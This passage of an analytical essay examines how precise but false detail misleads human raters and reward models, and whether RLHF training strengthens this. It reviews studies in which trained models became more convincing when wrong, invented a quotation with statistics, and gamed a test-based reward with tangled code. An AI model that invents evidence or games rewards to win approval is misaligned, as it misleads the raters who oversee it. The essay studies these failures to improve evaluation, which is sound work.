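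The kind of explanation in this study was already a known risk. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared model explanations with retrieved passages as aids to fact-checking, in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers. People relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Models have improved since then, but a more fluent explanation of a wrong answer may be even more convincing.

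Selected passages work well only if they contain what the rater needs. Krishna and colleagues highlighted sentences in a story of several thousand words to help freelancers check a summary. Accuracy was 92% with the highlights and 93% without them. Most of the freelancers they asked said the highlights were no substitute for reading the whole document.

One freelancer's comment supports the argument that specific claims are easier to check. The freelancer found searching the text useful for "very specific words, like names", but less so for words with synonyms. With sources to search, raters could therefore use specific details to find errors instead of taking them as a reason to trust the answer. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that real sources made people less likely to agree with wrong answers.

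### Explanations that argue both sides

If an explanation for an answer makes people too willing to accept it, adding the case against might correct this. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. The raters were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong.

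The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. If someone accepts ten answers and four are wrong, false trust is 40%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
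| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Unlike the false acceptance rate, false trust depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, people who saw both arguments and accepted answers at the same rates would have had a false trust of about 7%, without being any better at catching errors. False trust is therefore a poor measure for comparing studies with different shares of wrong answers.

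People who saw arguments for and against an answer showed the least false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers, probably because the argument against gave them a specific reason to doubt an answer they could not check. People who saw only an argument for the answer got only reasons to agree, and they accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw nothing extra.

The evidence for this is weak. Each group had only 25 people and gave about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so the 7-point difference between showing both arguments and showing nothing could easily be chance. People who saw the model's full reasoning had the same overall accuracy as those who saw both arguments (60.4%), and slightly better discrimination by d′. False trust was highest when people saw nothing, although Palod and colleagues write that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased it.

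The clearest difference was between people who knew the subject and people who didn't. Among those who saw only the answer, accuracy was 80% for people who said they already knew the solution and 46.7% for people who said they could not solve the problem. The groups are small and people may misjudge what they know, but this comparison comes closer to testing subject knowledge than comparing people by academic degree does.

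How well an opposing argument protects a rater from false detail depends largely on what the argument contains. "This figure may be too high" gives her little reason to doubt "483 mm", while "Steel expands by 12 millionths of its length per degree, so the answer should be about 48 mm" gives her a calculation to check. But a model could produce an equally precise argument against a correct answer, and a rater who can't check either argument might then believe whichever has more figures.

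Raters also cannot reliably tell which presentation helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. The most popular format, the favourite of 26%, set out a plan and then carried it out. When a solution in that format had an error, people found the faulty step 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions with a plan and 7.7% of the correct step-by-step ones.

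The gap in finding errors is large, but the difference in false alarms is weak evidence. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the percentages match 5 false alarms in 26 verdicts compared with 2 in 26. The formats also differed in length, wording and level of detail, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. A plan may make a solution look more careful, just as an exact figure does, but this experiment can't isolate either effect.

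### Checking claims one by one

Evaluators can also change the rating task by having raters judge each claim separately. The true date of the Forth Bridge's opening should then no longer make a false expansion figure seem more credible. But raters who can't check the figure may still find its precision convincing.

Krishna and colleagues had raters judge summaries either as a whole or clause by clause, and averaged the clause verdicts into a score. Judging by clause reduced the average standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary from 14.0 to 7.8 points out of 100. Raters agreed more, but this doesn't show that they were right more often. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because the average of twenty yes-or-no verdicts varies less than a single overall impression.

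Averaging also creates a new way for detail to help a wrong answer. An answer that says only "the bridge lengthens by 483 mm" scores zero, but it scores 90% if it adds nine true but irrelevant facts about other bridges. Krishna and colleagues recognise that some clauses matter more than others, though they weighted them all equally. For factual questions, the simplest remedy is to score only the claim that answers the question.

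The main drawback of checking every clause is the time it takes. At about ten words a clause, a 500-word answer has some 50 clauses. At 41.4 seconds each, checking them would take about 35 minutes, more than twice as long as one of Google's contractors had for an answer of that length. Judging a random half of the clauses halves the work and ranks summaries in much the same order, but it increases the spread between raters by 30% to 40%. It would also miss a single false figure half the time. Such misses matter more with today's models, whose errors are rarer than those in the summaries Krishna and colleagues used.

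### Scoring accuracy separately

Raters who can give only one score have to weigh an exact but doubtful figure against a vague but safe one. Separate scores for accuracy and helpfulness would let them reward "483 mm" for being usable without calling it true. The change would add little more than one question to the form.

Wu and Aji repeated their comparison with separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, but this doesn't seem to have helped crowdworkers judge accuracy. Crowdworkers' choices on accuracy gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. Long answers with about three minor errors scored higher, at 1,036. Even experts rated these long answers about as accurate as the short correct ones, with scores of 1,044 and 1,040.

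The change did affect GPT-4's judgments. When it gave a single overall rating, it preferred the long answers with several minor errors to the short correct ones, by 1,206 to 1,096. When it rated accuracy alone, it preferred the correct ones, by 1,158 to 993. So the new question helped a judge that could detect at least some of the errors. People who can't detect them can only base a separate accuracy score on their general impression of the answer. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers that were merely irrelevant.

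### Letting raters say "cannot tell"

A rater who must choose between "correct" and "wrong" may rely on anything that looks like evidence, including an exact figure. If she can answer "cannot tell", she doesn't have to guess. Offering that option should reduce false acceptance most on the subjects raters know least about.

An option to answer "can't tell" will not help a rater who wrongly thinks she can. Readers in Warren and colleagues' study felt nearly as well equipped to evaluate wrong answers as right ones, and an exact figure might strengthen that feeling. The option could then remove guesses about vague answers but leave mistaken confidence in precise ones, widening the gap between the two kinds of answer.

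A "cannot tell" option could reduce false acceptance yet widen the advantage of precise answers. Suppose 100 raters see the wrong answer "about half a metre" and another 100 see the wrong answer "483 mm". When forced to choose, 30 accept the first and 45 accept the second. When "cannot tell" is available, 15 of the 30 switch to it, but only 5 of the 45 do. False acceptance falls to 15% and 40%, but the gap grows from 15 to 25 percentage points. An experiment would have to compare groups with and without the option to test whether this happens. Lim and colleagues offered everyone "I cannot determine", so their study can't show what difference it made.

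A "cannot tell" option also leaves fewer verdicts. If 30% of raters choose it, an evaluation needs about 43% more raters to collect the same number of verdicts. Researchers should report "cannot tell" answers separately, because the raters who still give a verdict may be the best informed or only the most confident.

### Paying for errors found

Most raters earn the same whether or not they notice that a figure is wrong. A bonus for each error they find would give them a reason to do the calculation or look for a source. This should reduce the influence of detail when raters can check the figure, but have much less effect when they can't.

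A bonus that only rewards raters for rejecting wrong answers would lower the false acceptance rate by changing response bias, without improving discrimination. If a rater earns 25 cents for every wrong answer she rejects and loses nothing for rejecting a right one, she does best by rejecting everything. If she also loses 25 cents for every right answer she rejects, she should reject only answers that she thinks are more likely wrong than right.

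Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by paying raters 25 cents for each correct verdict, whether the answer they were judging was right or wrong. The raters still accepted about half of the wrong answers, so the money didn't make up for being unable to check them. But every group was offered the same bonus, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

Paying raters a bonus for finding errors is easy in an experiment, where the researcher knows which answers are wrong. In ordinary rating work, somebody has to find that out first. A company could plant answers with known errors among the real ones and pay raters for catching them, but the planted errors would need to be as varied and as hard to notice as the model's own. Otherwise raters would learn to find the planted errors and keep accepting the model's. Paying for errors found in real answers would require an expert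 to confirm each report, and nobody would check the plausible figures that no rater had questioned.

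## Whether training on human ratings increases unsupported detail

A rater who wrongly accepts "483 mm" misjudges a single answer. If a developer trains on that rating, the mistake can also affect answers that no rater sees. The reward model could plausibly learn to favour figures, and the language model could then learn to supply them with or without grounds, though either step can fail.

### From a mild preference to a habit

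Suppose raters choose between "a few centimetres", which is true, and "483 mm", which isn't, and 60% of them prefer the second. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula that leaderboards use, so the scores that fit these choices best differ by

ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

in favour of the wrong answer.

RLHF usually also penalises the language model for drifting from how it wrote before. If the penalty has weight β, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of "483 mm" by e^(0.41/β). With β = 1, a model that used to write each version half the time would write "483 mm" 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. Developers usually set β much lower. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold and the model would write "483 mm" 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it can still turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

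The false figure loses its advantage if enough raters catch the error. If one rater in six looks up how steel expands and chooses the true answer, the preference for "483 mm" falls from 60% to 50%. If more raters check, the true answer gets the higher score. Training will therefore probably favour false figures mainly on questions that few raters check.

Training on human ratings could increase unsupported detail even if experiments showed that raters give precision exactly the credit it deserves. If expert raters choose exact answers only when the figures are right, and the figures usually are right, a reward model that can't check them may learn to give higher scores to any answer with figures. A language model can then raise its score by inventing some.

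### False acceptance before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Raters judged a model's answers to 250 reading questions and 250 programming problems from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

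For the reading questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now long outdated model, with two different reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this kind of task, and the other had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

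| Task and source of reward | False acceptance rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false acceptance rates cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems can't distort the comparison. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time on a task with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

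The results also suggest that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve answers. After the model was trained with the first reward model, raters approved 6.0 more answers per 100 and made 15.6 more mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer adds an approval and a mistake, while accepting a right one adds an approval and removes a mistake. Since the model was right about as often as before, raters must have accepted about 10.8 more wrong answers per 100 and 4.8 fewer right ones. The same calculation for the Arena reward model shows that raters accepted 8.4 more wrong answers and 1.0 more right ones. For programs, they accepted about 14 more wrong ones and no more or fewer right ones.

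Raters didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read.

None of this shows that the trained model gave more specific detail, because Wen and colleagues did not count figures or names. They found that the reading model tended to invent evidence both before and after RLHF, but that raters found the later inventions more convincing, while some of the earlier ones were irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model also contradicted itself less and made subtler reasoning errors. Specific detail can't explain the result for programs. There, the trained model wrote tangled code that raters struggled to follow,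 so they relied on simple tests, which the code often passed.

### One rater and two quotations

The best example of figures persuading a rater comes from a question about what could happen if money were redirected towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Before RLHF, the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and defended it in general terms. After RLHF, it chose the same answer but defended it with two quotations full of figures. The rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

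Some of the statistics that Wen and colleagues present as fabricated are genuine. The first quotation gives a 2006 estimate by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy. Suber (2012), in *Open Access*, reports the same estimate in almost identical words at the start of his chapter on economics. That chapter also discusses redirecting money to open-access journals, so the question was almost certainly based on this passage.

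The second quotation does look invented. It credits Robert Kiley and colleagues with a 2008 estimate that open access would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year. Neither the chapter nor its notes contain this estimate. The chapter does describe a study of Australia, but it reports that the benefits of open access were 51 times the costs. Kiley is a real person, whom Suber thanks in the book's acknowledgements.

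The genuine figures don't support the model's answer either, since a gain to the national economy is not a gain to publishers. The rater therefore saw a true but irrelevant statistic next to an apparently invented one, and we can't tell from the comment which was more persuasive. Checking might even have made things worse, because anyone who found the first quotation in the passage might then have trusted the second.

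This pair of answers is close to the missing experiment, because the model produced arguments for the same wrong answer first without figures and then with them. But the later argument also included quotations and named researchers, and this is only one case.

### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the effect on reading questions. They had planned to build on the study, and examined its code after noticing that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

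Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the story. It therefore couldn't check which answer was right and could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. The language model saw little of the story either, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened ones in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not contain enough information to answer the question.

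The open-access example fits this account. The genuine statistic comes from the start of the chapter, which the shortened version would have included, so the model could copy it. But it would have had to make up anything it claimed to quote from later in the chapter.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on Arena votes but gave both models the full story. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer rather than after. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it stayed around 50%. Their appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70%, so the starting point is uncertain, but the improvement is large either way.

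The new instructions also discouraged invention directly. They told the language model that a checker would mark which of its quotations matched the story exactly, and told the reward model not to trust quotations that didn't match. Under those instructions, the made-up quotation about Australia should have lowered the model's score. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the instructions and how much from access to the full story.

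The critics' claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information is too strong. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. When they again hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the language model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new instructions were therefore enough to remove the hacking, even with that information missing. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to persuade.

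They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the corrected model's remaining wrong answers. If the false acceptance rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, then with accuracy up from 49% to 72%, raters would accept about 20 wrong answers for every 100 questions instead of 24, because the model would give fewer wrong answers.

The critique weakens the programming result less. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

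Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the online forum LessWrong in December 2025. They said they had deliberately withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and had never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive people. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies might still have this problem even if the leading ones can afford to train on long documents.

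The reply is persuasive when applied to some raters. A contractor who has little time and doesn't know astrophysics can't judge an answer about it much better than a reward model can judge an answer about a passage it hasn't seen. But the raters in this study did have the passage, and the original paper described its training as standard without mentioning that the reward model lacked the passage. The reading results show what can happen when the model doesn't know the answer and its reward can't depend on the truth, but they are a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

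The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

### Do automated scorers prefer detail or vagueness?

Even if raters like specific detail, that preference can affect training only if a reward model learns it. Studies of automated scorers seem to conflict on whether this happens.

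For *OffsetBias*, Park and colleagues wrote pairs of answers by hand to test six kinds of bias in judge models, which are language models that choose between answers. Each pair had a good answer and a bad one with a feature that might sway the judge, such as concrete detail. They report that judges favour such detail even in wrong answers. *JudgeBiasBench* (2026), a later set of tests, reports a similar finding.

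In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, however, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague answers more than people do. They used the rewriting method RATE to produce pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then compared people's choices with the reward models'. Across all five features, the reward models chose the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and disagreed with people in about 40%.

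These findings can both be true. Park and colleagues tested whether detail can make a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not compare right answers with wrong ones, and their vague answers were also broader, so a reward model that chose a vague answer may have been rewarding its breadth. The same scorer could easily prefer "483 mm" to a correct but plainer answer and also prefer a broad survey of bridge design to a close look at expansion.

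The comparison with people is also relative. If people chose the vague answer 25% of the time and a reward model chose it 45% of the time, the reward model would favour vagueness more than people do but still choose the specific answer more often than not.

The two studies also don't show how often these biases matter in practice. Park and colleagues designed their wrong answers to tempt judges, so their tests can show that the weakness exists but not how often it would affect judges' ratings of ordinary answers.

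It is therefore risky to assume that a reward model will reproduce raters' preferences accurately. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the specific answer, but the reward model favors broader answers and predicts that only 45% will. It then scores the specific answer 0.20 lower than the broader one, whereas an accurate reward model would score it 0.41 higher. RLHF would make the language model vaguer, even though most raters preferred the specific answer.

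### Penalising claims without support

Developers can counter the incentive to invent details by penalizing unsupported claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

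With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points, so an answer that has probability p of being right scores on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

This is positive only when p is above 0.75. For the engineer who was unsure of the temperature change, "48 mm" had about an 8% chance of being right, so it would score about −2.7 on average. "A few centimetres" was certain to be true, so it would score 1. Kalai and colleagues wrote mainly about tests, but the same scoring can serve as a reward in training.

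Training can penalise unsupported claims in long answers without making a model vague. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model only for the accuracy of its claims, it learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers, since the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make few claims. They therefore rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance together. On six sets of questions, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while answers became 23% more detailed.

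*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) takes a stricter approach than Ellinger and Groh's training method, which lets a model give a vaguer answer when it is uncertain. It gives an answer one point if everything in it is correct and zero otherwise. Under this rule, a model should leave out any detail it is uncertain about, because one wrong date loses the point. The method reduced the rate of false claims by 39.3%, and the trained model answered "I don't know" more often on short questions.

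These methods don't rely on raters to judge whether a figure is true, so they avoid the problem of raters being persuaded by false detail. But the methods that check claims against sources are limited by what those sources contain. A checker can easily reject "483 mm", but it will find nothing about an invented survey of 312 bridges, so the developer has to decide how to score claims that the sources don't cover. If the checker penalises only claims that its sources contradict, the model isn't penalised for the survey and learns to invent things that nobody has written about. If it penalises every claim it can't confirm, the model also loses points for true but obscure facts, which are often the ones people most need.
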